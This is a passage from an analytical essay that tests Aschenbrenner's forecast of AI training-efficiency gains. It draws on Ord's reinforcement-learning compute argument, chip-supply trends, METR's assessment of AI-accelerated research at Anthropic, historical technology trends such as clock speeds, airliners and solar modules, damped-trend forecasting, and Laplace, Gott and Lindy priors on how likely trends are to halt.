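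### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord argued in October 2025 that this substitute for pre-training would soon require very large amounts of compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, giving the model 100 times as much compute for each answer typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising scores from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

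By this estimate, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude (OOM) more compute as longer reasoning does for the same improvement. Earlier estimates suggested that running a model with 1,000 times as much compute helps about as much as pre-training it with 100 times as much, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord concluded that a step of that size would need about a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He thinks this is because a model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write a very long answer and learn only whether it was right.

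Early reasoning models improved cheaply because they started with so little of this training. If pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs R, the total is 1 + R, and the price of the next tenfold increase in R depends on its starting point:

| Reinforcement learning, R | Total training cost | Total after a tenfold increase in R | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
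| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached R = 1 in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind, which would leave them at most one more cheap increase. The essay *METR Time Horizons* similarly argued that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, and that this growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

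Researchers at Epoch AI replied that the cost of running such models is a temporary burden, because the price of a given capability falls so quickly. If a new ability requires answers 30 times as long, and prices fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, then after about 16 months the new ability will cost no more than the old one did. This is a good reply for customers who can wait, but it helps much less at the frontier, where running the best models has become more expensive each year. It also doesn't address the cost of training.

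Ord's slopes come from a few charts whose compute axes had no numbers, and they describe the methods of 2024 and 2025. A more efficient way to do reinforcement learning would reduce the compute needed for each step of improvement, just as better pre-training methods did. Capability gains have not slowed since he wrote, but that doesn't refute him, because OpenAI's pre-training began to improve again a few months later and may account for part of those gains.

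### Why training compute can't outgrow chip supply for long

Epoch AI updated its main trends on 5 November 2026:

| Trend | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times a year (0.7 OOM) | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year (0.4 OOM) | Since 2024, after about 6 times in 2023 |
| Best ECI score | 14 points a year | Since September 2024 |

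The figure for training compute is an average over many years and may not hold for every recent year. Anson Ho thought models had improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and gw's account of OpenAI implies the same.

When training runs grow fivefold a year and sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold, the share of new chips that a single run needs doubles every year. Suppose the largest run uses 2% of the year's new computing power. The next year's largest run would use 4%, and after six years the share would reach 128%, more than the year's entire supply. Older chips, longer runs and shorter number formats postpone that date, but they don't change the yearly doubling. Well before then, the largest run would be competing for chips with experiments and paying customers.

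Training compute still has room to grow for some years. By Suleyman's figures, OpenAI may have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the site could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 26 times the figure for Sol's base model. Fivefold annual growth would use up that margin in two years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would add about seven months.

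Epoch AI found some signs that growth in chip sales was slowing further, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between generations of chips. If growth in training compute fell to the 2.5-fold annual rate, it would add 1.6 OOM in four years instead of 2.8. Efficiency would then have to improve by an extra factor of two every year to keep effective compute rising at its past rate. Aschenbrenner had assumed growth of 0.5 OOM a year. Recent training runs have grown faster than that, but chip sales are growing more slowly.

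A steady rise in ECI may coexist with slower gains in messier work, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that forecasters would infer from ECI scores with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured.

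### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to examine what underlies benchmark trends was METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

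METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times.

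METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role. In informal polls, some staff estimated a speed-up of as much as 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight.

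Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which an outsider would need to test Aschenbrenner's forecast.

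The public chart can also be interpreted more mildly. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that the points fit fairly well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

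### Two explanations for the faster trend

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes the weaker judgement that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that review and has not seen the redacted evidence.

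Cotra then works backwards from the doubling. Effective compute grows through physical compute, at c OOM a year, and through efficiency, at a OOM a year. If the total rate doubles and c stays the same, efficiency must grow at

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. If a and c were equal, as Aschenbrenner assumed, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast. If efficiency had been growing twice as fast as compute, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

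She assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that doubling progress through labour alone takes four times the labour. This implies that AI multiplies researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Since faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, she raises her guess to about 10 and notes that the staff polls gave a similar figure. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speed-up keeps compounding.

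Her arithmetic is sound, but it starts from the assumption that AI caused the doubling. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts this. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no change then and began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the industry is not moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic started large-scale reasoning training later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents available then were too weak.

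This fits METR's finding that the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when all developers are included, and its view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, but the reasons for that guess are redacted. I expect the two accounts' predictions to diverge soon. Anthropic's scores should stay on a straight line at the new slope if late reasoning training explains the change, but the line should steepen if AI is compounding its own progress.

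There is too little data so far to choose. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* on 4 December that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Fable 5.2, its best public model, scored 179.4. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, that gap is about three months of progress.

### Scoring Aschenbrenner's forecast

Three of the four years in Aschenbrenner's forecast have passed. At a steady pace, his range of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 implies a gain over GPT-4 of 6 to 180 times by now, with a central figure of about 30.

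He looks about right on the compute needed to match GPT-4. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 85% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%, after training with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If GPT-4 took 10²⁵ FLOP, that is a 33-fold gain, though the smaller model reasons at length before it answers and probably learned from larger models. Magic's results suggest a bigger gain on code. Its run with about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP predicted private code as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro did. If V4 Pro is at least as good as GPT-4 at predicting such code, the gain is 67-fold or more, though Magic built its model with programming in mind.

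The best models are much harder to assess, because capability can rise steadily while its causes change. A rising ECI score combines the effects of physical compute, more efficient pre-training, reasoning training and longer answers. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with no improvement in pre-training loss, so the gain didn't come from better pre-training methods producing a stronger base model. An ECI trend of 14 points a year therefore doesn't show that efficiency in Aschenbrenner's sense, which excludes reasoning, has kept growing by half an OOM a year.

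Pre-training loss leaves out reasoning, but it still combines compute with efficiency. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4 and its 0.76 model. On Magic's code tests, a tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by 4% to 9%. At those rates, OpenAI's improvement was worth between about 80 and 26,000 times as much effective compute, or 1.9 to 4.4 OOM. To find the part due to efficiency, we have to divide by the growth in training compute, which OpenAI has not published:

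| Assumed growth in training compute since GPT-4 | Efficiency gain if 10 times the compute lowers loss by 9% | If it lowers loss by 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times (the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4 times | 1,300 times |
| 370 times (Epoch AI's trend since March 2023) | 0.2 times | 70 times |

A value of 0.2 would mean that OpenAI's methods had become worse, which is hard to believe, so that combination of assumptions is probably wrong. Of the other three values, one is below Aschenbrenner's range, one is near its middle, and one is far above it. The calculation also applies Magic's slope to OpenAI's text and ignores the change of tokeniser. OpenAI could considerably narrow the spread of these values by publishing the training compute behind each point on its chart.

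## How often do long technological trends stop, and how suddenly?

The record of AI efficiency covers little more than a decade, and developers have kept much of the recent data secret. Cost records for some other technologies go back much further, and researchers have used them to test how well extending a trend would have predicted later progress.

### Forecasting the cost of technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected the yearly costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They chose various past dates, fitted several forecasting rules to the data available by each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual later costs.

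Two rules predicted costs about equally well. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the results were close because production of almost every technology grew exponentially. If cost falls 20% per doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, both rules predict a 20% fall every two years.

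The rules give different predictions only when production stops growing exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had hardly any such cases, since production in their database rarely fell much. In AI, research corresponds to production, so their results support extending the efficiency trend while research keeps expanding. They are little help in predicting what would happen if research budgets stopped growing.

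Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is that year's random shock. Shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a product 20% dearer this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old line. To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds τ times the average past change. The expected squared error is then roughly proportional to

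τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from new shocks piling up. The second comes from misjudging the drift and repeating the mistake every year. With five years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They detected no bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

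Their method gives a rough idea of how uncertain Aschenbrenner's forecast should be. In their data, faster progress is also more erratic, with a yearly scatter of about three-quarters of the yearly improvement, or about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) for a trend of 0.5 OOM a year. If the trend is estimated from eleven yearly changes, and good and bad years tend to come in runs, the typical forecast error after four years is about 1.2 OOM. The central forecast is still a hundredfold gain, with about a two-in-three chance of a gain between 7-fold and 1,500-fold. The chance of less than a tenfold gain is about one in five, and the chance of no gain is about 6%.

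These odds are only illustrative, because nobody has eleven clean yearly measurements of AI efficiency. A gain of 3.2 times a year is also faster than that of any technology in the data. The fastest was DNA sequencing, which became about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

### Nearly half of algorithm families barely improved

Progress in algorithms is a closer comparison for training methods than the costs of aluminium and beer. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the exact methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if it needed fewer steps in the worst case on very large problems.

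Nearly half the algorithm families improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially with problem size with one whose running time grew much more slowly. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, unlike hardware, which got faster fairly smoothly.

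Progress ended abruptly for one family of algorithms, which arranges data in the search tree that is quickest to use. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n³ steps for n items, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one that takes about n log n. For a thousand items, the second method cut the number of steps by a factor of roughly 100,000. Fifty years later, nobody had found a better exact method.

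Progress across the whole field slowed too. Researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms were already as good as mathematics allows, the easier discoveries had been made, or researchers had moved on to approximate methods.

Nobody has proved that any training method is the best possible, so AI may be further from that kind of stop. Training also has many parts, such as the network design, the optimiser and the data. If each part improves in rare jumps at different times, the total can still rise fairly steadily. But gains here also depend on problem size. The median family improved 6% a year for problems with a thousand items and 28% a year for problems with a billion, so part of what looks like faster discovery may come from applying the same discoveries to bigger problems.

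Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at practical programs and found much steadier progress. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Gains varied from year to year but were rarely zero. Perhaps half of the progress in chess and Go came from better hardware rather than better methods.

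Grace's sixth domain was machine learning. In 2013, a year after AlexNet, she found "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, with faster recent gains on some vision tasks. By 2017 AI Impacts, a research group she helped found, was warning readers that the finding was out of date because machine learning had since sped up. Grace had partly anticipated this problem, noting that when progress slows on one measure, it always speeds up on some other, and that a one-point rise in a translation program's accuracy may matter far more at 90% than at 30%.

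### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 66 megahertz in early 1993 and at 3.06 gigahertz in late 2002, a rise of about 50% a year. It reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and then the rapid growth stopped. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz, a rise of about 2.5% a year.

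The rise had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its length and width and lower its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit on the chip, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each switch uses about a third as much energy (0.7³), so even at the higher speed each transistor uses about half as much power. The chip therefore holds twice as many transistors but gives off no more heat than before.

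By the early 2000s engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy of each switch falls only to 0.7 of its old value. At the higher clock speed, each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers could not cool such chips cheaply, so they stopped raising the clock speed and put several processors on each chip.

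Experts had seen the problem. Dennard's 1974 paper notes that leakage does not shrink with the transistor. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer, warned a conference that chips would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. But that year's official industry roadmap projected clock speeds above 11 gigahertz by 2010, and Intel did not cancel its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium until October 2004.

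How severe the break looks depends on the measure. Clock speed nearly stopped rising within about two years. Speed on a single program, which the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson have tracked for decades, grew about 52% a year until 2003, 23% a year until 2011, and only 3.5% a year by the late 2010s. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years for at least another decade. Similarly, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly moved for two years while its models' capability scores kept rising.

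Progress in algorithms may depend on progress in hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that researchers can't explore most of them until they have faster computers. If so, methods suited to many processors working in parallel should have kept improving after clock speeds stalled. Modern AI training is one such method, and its history fits Hanson's idea. The idea also implies that progress would slow if the supply of parallel computing stopped growing.

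### The cruising speed of airliners

The cruising speed of airliners rose from about 200 miles an hour with the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, to nearly 600 with the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. At that pace, about 5% a year, airliners would have reached 2,000 miles an hour in the early 1980s. Instead, almost every airliner since the 707 has flown at about the same speed or slightly slower.

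The obstacle was the speed of sound. As an aircraft approaches it, shock waves form on the wings and drag rises steeply. Engineers knew this in the 1940s and knew how to overcome it, because military aircraft were already flying faster than sound. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned far more fuel per passenger than a slower jet, its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land, and airlines put only 14 into service.

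In aviation, most experts expected the trend toward faster airliners to continue. Twenty-six airlines reserved 122 of the supersonic airliners that Boeing planned, and Boeing designed the 747 to carry cargo once faster aircraft had taken its passengers. Some dissented, notably Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, who argued throughout the 1960s that noise and cost would defeat supersonic travel. The United States Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic project in 1971.

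Airliner speeds abruptly stopped rising. Faster airliners were physically possible, but too few customers would pay for them. Progress in AI efficiency could stop for the same reason if further gains required experiments that cost more than the gains were worth, though the large rewards described earlier make this unlikely soon.

### The price of solar modules

A solar module cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to $0.82. Farmer and Lafond estimate that it fell about 10% a year on average from 1980. At that rate, modules would have cost about 26 cents per watt by 2024. By the end of that year Chinese factories were selling them for around 10 cents, although many were losing money at that price.

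In the mid-2000s prices stopped falling and rose for several years, partly because manufacturers ran short of purified silicon. Nagy and colleagues noted at the time that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary, and prices did then fall faster than before. But someone looking at the chart in 2008 might well have concluded that the trend was over.

The decline continued because governments in Japan, Germany and China subsidised the market, production grew enormously, and manufacturers made cells thinner and more efficient in ever larger factories. Modules are also small and standardised, so factories could repeat and improve the same process millions of times.

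Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, so even a careful forecaster in 2013 could not have been sure that they would get cheaper. The price of solar electricity also depends on other parts of the installation, which have become cheaper more slowly than modules.

In all these cases, knowing what drives a trend helps to forecast it. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) asked forecasters whether known causes supported or opposed a trend. Using the answers to weight each extrapolation made the forecasts more accurate. A processor engineer in 2001 could name a specific cause opposing the trend and estimate when it would start to matter. Nobody has yet found an equally specific barrier to better training methods, although shortages of text or of compute for experiments might become one.

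### Why forecasters bend the line

A forecaster with no specific reason to expect a break can still assume that growth will fade gradually. Statisticians call this damping a trend.

In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) compared straight-line forecasts with damped ones, in which the trend gradually flattens. They used 1,001 series, mostly of sales, economic statistics and population. The average error was 18.1% for straight-line forecasts and 16.2% for damped ones. Damping made a negligible difference one step ahead and helped most at long range, where straight-line forecasts tended to overshoot.

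Damping is easy to apply to the efficiency forecast. At a steady 0.5 OOM a year, four years give 2 OOM, or 100 times. Suppose instead that the rate falls by a quarter each year. The yearly gains are then 0.5, 0.375, 0.281 and 0.211 OOM, which add up to 1.37 OOM, or about 23 times. Other rates of decline give these results:

| Yearly fall in the growth rate | Gain after four years | Gain if the pattern continued for ever |
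|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | No limit |
| 10% | 52 times | 100,000 times |
| 25% | 23 times | 100 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 10 times |

In Gardner and McKenzie's version, the rate also falls before the first year, which lowers the 23 to about 11. The low end of Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 1,000 times therefore allows for a large slowdown. If the first year's gain were 0.5 OOM, the rate could fall by 45% every year and the total gain would still reach tenfold. Reaching his central figure of 100 would require the rate not to fall at all.

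The evidence for damping has kept accumulating. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) draws on a contest with 100,000 time series, and the first principle it recommends is to dampen trends. Even the crude rule of cutting the trend in half did well. Halving the efficiency trend gives 0.25 OOM a year, so a tenfold gain would take four years.

Applying this rule mechanically to AI would be a mistake, however. Most yearly series in a sample that Gardner and McKenzie examined had strong trends, and damping made little difference to them. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, recommends damping as a benchmark but concedes that it may forecast too little growth for such series. In his interpretation, if each period's growth rate is φ times the last, the trend should run for an average of φ/(1 − φ) periods before it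 changes. If the rate falls by a quarter each year, φ is 0.75 and the average run is three years. AI efficiency has been improving for much longer than that, so this may be too much damping.

But Aschenbrenner's trend is straight only on a logarithmic scale. In ordinary units it is exponential, so it assumes steeper growth than the straight lines that overshot in Gardner and McKenzie's tests. Gardner and McKenzie called exponential trends "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

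### Which trends should count?

The technology studies support extending a trend for a decade, while the forecasting competitions support projecting that it will slow. They disagree partly because of how researchers chose their data.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen in the United States even though experts predicted for decades that it would be low. They judged each technology on its whole history, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so they may have dropped some that improved at first and then stalled. Of the 53 that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals. The chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so the study would have missed any break in those trends in 1973, when an oil crisis drove up the price of many raw materials.

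Famous trends are an even more biased sample, because people remember the ones that lasted. In 2010 advisers to the American president wrote that better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had "in many areas". Sherry and Thompson traced the claim to a single example, programs that solve linear equations. OpenAI compared its own work on AI efficiency with trends in DNA sequencing, solar energy and transistor density, all celebrated successes. Yet progress in DNA sequencing had slowed sharply. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell about a thousandfold from 2007 to 2011, but only about twentyfold in the next ten years.

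Grace found the same bias within one field. Programs that solve logic problems improved by 5% to 15% a year in competitions, where the organisers chose the tests in advance. Surveys that used test problems chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. She therefore advises treating many published rates as optimistic.

People noticed the trend in AI efficiency because it was fast. Some of its measured speed may be luck, which is a reason to expect somewhat slower gains in future even if nothing about the research changes. The historical cases above are also a biased sample. Clock speeds and airliners are standard examples of trends that broke, so two breaks in three cases don't imply that a trend has a two-thirds chance of breaking.

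AI training is more like technologies with falling costs and growing production than like a typical algorithm family. Nearly half of algorithm families barely improved, which would make a long stall quite likely if AI training were typical of them. But many of those families address problems that attracted little attention or already had the best possible solution, while training methods have improved for more than a decade with vast sums behind them. Among technologies with falling costs and growing production, a complete stop within four years was uncommon, and large errors in the predicted rate were normal. AI belongs in this group only as long as its research inputs keep growing. If companies stopped expanding their staff and their compute for experiments, very few past cases would be comparable.

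## Who bears the burden of proof?

Aschenbrenner took the phrase "burden of proof" from the law. A court has to decide every case, even when the evidence is poor, so it needs a rule about who loses when neither side has proved much. In a criminal trial the prosecutor carries the burden, so if the prosecutor's evidence falls short, the defendant goes free, even if the jurors suspect he did it.

The law also sets how strong the proof must be, and this depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or 91%. In most civil cases mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, so the threshold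 is 50%.

The everyday expectation that whoever makes a claim should usually support it doesn't help much with forecasts, because both sides are making a claim. "Efficiency gains will stop by 2027" needs support, and so does "efficiency gains will continue until 2027". Forecasters also don't have to choose between the two, since they can put the chance of a halt at 10% or 40% and leave others to decide what to do about it.

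### How heavy is the burden?

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, expresses burdens of proof as probabilities. He wrote it in 2021, when he was co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, to answer people who thought forecasts of world-changing AI were too wild to take seriously. He suggests that these people usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, very few start-ups become the next Google, so a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what makes this company different. The comparison gives a prior probability, which is the probability before anyone looks at the details, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to overcome it.

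Bayes's theorem shows how much evidence that is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the prior probability of a halt within four years is 24%, or odds of about 1 to 3. Someone who wants to show that a halt is as likely as not then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3. With a prior of 6%, the ratio would have to be about 16, and with a prior of 0.1%, about 1,000.

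In these terms, Aschenbrenner claims in his footnote that a sudden halt has a low prior probability. He doesn't say how low, so readers can't tell whether a sceptic needs one good argument or overwhelming proof.

### What twelve unbroken years imply

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to get a probability from an unbroken record, known as the rule of succession. Suppose that gains have the same chance p of continuing each year, that nobody knows p, and that every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. After n unbroken years, the chance of k more is

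∫ pⁿ⁺ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, about 12 years after AlexNet. With n = 12, the chance that gains continue for another year is 13/14, which leaves a 1 in 14 chance of a halt. The chance that they continue for four years is 13/17, which leaves 4/17, or about 24%.

The yearly risk of a halt shrinks as the record grows, from 1/14 in the first year to 1/17 in the fourth. Gains continued in 2025 and 2026, so someone applying the rule now would use n = 14 and put the chance of a halt in 2027 at 1/16.

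*Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) starts from a different idea, that we are probably not observing a thing at a special moment in its life. If the present falls at a random point in a trend's life, there is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of that life has passed, so its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. A trend that has lasted 12 years therefore has a 95% chance of lasting between four months and 468 years more. That range is too wide to be useful, but the same reasoning gives a chance of t ÷ (T + t) that a trend of age T ends within t more years. For a 12-year-old trend, the chance of ending within four years is 4/16, or 25%, almost the same as Laplace's answer.

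Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. With one case undecided, 94.55% had left office within the predicted range. This confirms that the range is about right for a large group chosen on an arbitrary date. It doesn't make the rule a good guide to any particular leader, since a forecaster could learn much more from that leader's age or next election. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) finds "a grain of truth" in Gott's method but denies that it has the universal predictive power he claims.

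A third rule of thumb, the Lindy effect, says that the longer a book or an idea has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. In a common version, the average remaining life equals the present age. This is true if the chance of reaching age x falls in proportion to 1/x². A 12-year-old trend then has a (12/16)², or 56%, chance of reaching 16, so the chance of a halt within four years is 44%. That is higher than under Laplace's rule, even though people usually cite the Lindy effect as a reason for confidence. Half of all 12-year-old trends would end within five years, but a few very long-lived ones raise the average remaining life to 12 years.

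The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Method | Starting assumption | Chance of a halt within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, borrowing from other trends | Similar trends have already run for 48 years without a halt (invented figure) | 6% |
| Laplace, with a different prior (due to Harold Jeffreys) | The yearly chance of continuing is more likely to be extreme than middling | 13% |
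| Laplace | Every yearly chance is equally likely | 24% |
| Gott | The present is a random moment in the trend's life | 25% |
| Laplace, counting from the Transformer in 2017 | Seven unbroken years instead of 12 | 33% |
| Lindy | Average remaining life equals present age | 44% |

Before any record exists, Laplace's usual starting assumption gives gains a 50% chance of stopping in the first year. That is too pessimistic for a young technology that is attracting money and talent, which is a good reason to base the starting assumption on other trends, as in the top row. The random-walk estimate, based on other technologies' costs, also gave about a 6% chance of no gain over four years.

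The rules also need to define "unbroken". No image-recognition design that Hernandez and Brown tested improved on the 2014 leader until 2017, so the record already contains two halts if a year without a gain counts as one. If only a permanent stop counts, the record couldn't have contained a halt, because people call a trend unbroken only while it continues.

### Why knowledge of causes matters more

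Laplace illustrated his rule with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will than the rule implies. The rule also misjudges how long people will live, because it uses only their current age and leaves out what doctors know about why people die at different ages. It gives a 12-year-old girl a 24% chance of dying within four years, but in a rich country the true figure is below 0.1%. It gives a 117-year-old woman about a 3% chance of dying in the same period, when the true figure is above 90%.

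Forecasters also know some of the causes of AI efficiency gains. Research budgets have been growing very fast, which makes a halt next year less likely than an average over all possible trends would suggest. But staff and chips can't keep growing at recent rates for long, so the yearly risk of a halt may rise as the record lengthens, whereas Laplace's rule predicts that it will fall.

Aschenbrenner also did not write at a random moment. People write long essays about a trend once it has become famous and lucrative, which could be early in its life or near its peak. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes clear that Gott's argument depends on the time of observation not being special.

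Karnofsky's own use of Laplace's idea shows that a short record proves little. He describes a report, *Semi-informative Priors*, which applied an extended version of the rule to people's failure so far to build artificial general intelligence. Based only on how long and how hard people had tried, it put the chance of success by 2036 at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Karnofsky concludes that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next decade or so. In an email published as Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he explains that such estimates are mainly useful for rebutting the idea of a "giant burden of proof". By the same reasoning, 12 years of successful efficiency research are only modest evidence against a halt in the next four.

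### A trend can continue and still slow down

If a sceptic fails to show that gains will halt, that doesn't mean they will continue at the old rate. Aschenbrenner attached his footnote to a forecast of about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, but in the footnote he argues only against a sudden halt.

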